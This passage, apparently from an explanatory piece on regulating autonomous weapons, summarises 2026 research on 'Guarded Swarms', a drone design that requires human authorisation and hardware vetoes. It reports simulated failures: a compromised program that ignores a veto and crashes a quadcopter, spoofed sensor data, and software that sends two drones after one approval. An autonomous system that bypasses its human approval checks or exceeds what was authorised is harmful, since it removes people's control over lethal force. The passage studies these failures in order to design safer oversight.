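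Kallenborn suggests sorting autonomous weapons by risk, as the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals. Defensive turrets at sea that shoot down missiles would be in the lowest tier. Offensive weapons that use machine learning to target people would be higher, and autonomous nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would be highest and never permitted. But a drone built to intercept can usually fly somewhere else and attack, so an exemption for defence would be safer if it applied only within a fixed distance of the protected place and only against objects with nobody aboard.

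### Making approval part of the machine

Engineers could also try to build drones that cannot act without authorisation. A group of computer scientists in Munich, Rome and Molise published several papers in 2026 on a design called Guarded Swarms. Its coordination software requires a person's approval as an input, and separate electronics on each vehicle can block dangerous commands.

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, describe software that creates missions, using the example of a small aircraft approaching a coast. If radar and radio sensors agree about the object within a short time, the software records a candidate target. If a camera then confirms it, the candidate becomes a confirmed threat. The software creates a mission only when it has both a confirmed threat and a human supervisor's authorisation. Each piece of evidence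 expires after a set time, so the software can't combine old sightings to justify a new attack. If the supervisor says no, the threat stays on record and no drone leaves.

The electronics would sit between each vehicle's controller and its motors. *Guarded Swarms* (2026) describes circuits that limit thrust and tilt, sense nearby obstacles and provide an emergency stop. Each could block a command within microseconds, whatever the software was doing. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes moving some of the timing and authorisation rules into programmable chips. All three papers present designs, and none reports a test on real drones.

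*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the first running version, a simulation of two quadcopters and a ground vehicle on 400 metres of coast. The simulated vehicles ran real autopilot code, but the safety board was another program on the same computer, and a script stood in for the human supervisor.

In 60 runs, the team gave the system a reason not to act. The sensors disagreed in 20 runs, the camera's confirmation arrived too late in 20, and the supervisor refused in 20. The system never created a mission. With only 20 runs of each kind, the true failure rate for any one kind could be as high as 16 per cent.

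The team then attacked the system, in one test using a compromised program to steer a quadcopter towards a building. When the safety board sent its veto to that same program, the program ignored it, and the quadcopter hit the building in all ten runs. When a separate gate enforced the veto, the quadcopter stopped about six metres short in all ten. The same principle applies to the planning-only limit. If the program that proposes a change to a drone's orders also checks whether a person approved it, the check gives little protection once that program fails.

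Human approval also had weaknesses. When the team fed in false sensor data about a nonexistent aircraft, the system reported a confirmed threat every time. Only the supervisor's refusal prevented a mission, and a real supervisor would have seen the same false data.

Approvals also had to arrive in time. Those given up to 10 seconds after the first confirmation worked in every run, but those given after 20 seconds never did, because the evidence had expired. The designers had chosen the expiry times, and a longer one would give people more time to think but let drones act on older information.

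The most telling failure was a collision between two quadcopters. In an early version, an authorisation stayed valid for a while, and the software issued a new mission to the nearest quadcopter each time the camera confirmed the intruder again. As the intruder moved, the nearest quadcopter changed, so the software sent both after the same target. The safety board did not prevent the collision because its only distance sensor pointed forwards. Borghoff and colleagues fixed the fault by assigning each target only once.

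This resembled the fishing port case on a smaller scale, because a person had approved one interception and the software sent two drones. Under this design, a person must approve the mission, as in reading (b), but a central program then chooses the drone without further approval, as in reading (c). Borghoff and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor in their design approves the conditions for acting rather than each step.

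The circuits have a more basic limitation when the drones are weapons. They can detect that a vehicle is tilting too far or is about to hit something, but not that three other drones are already on their way to the same truck. An attack drone also has to hit its target, so a circuit that stopped it short of every obstacle would make it useless. The hardware would instead have to control the warhead and arm it only for a target and time that a person had approved.

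The proposed programmable chips come closer to this, because they could block any change of orders that arrived without a valid authorisation, provided the drone's other software could not rewrite them. But the drone's owner could still reprogram the chips, so a foreign inspector would again have to worry that this would happen after the visit.
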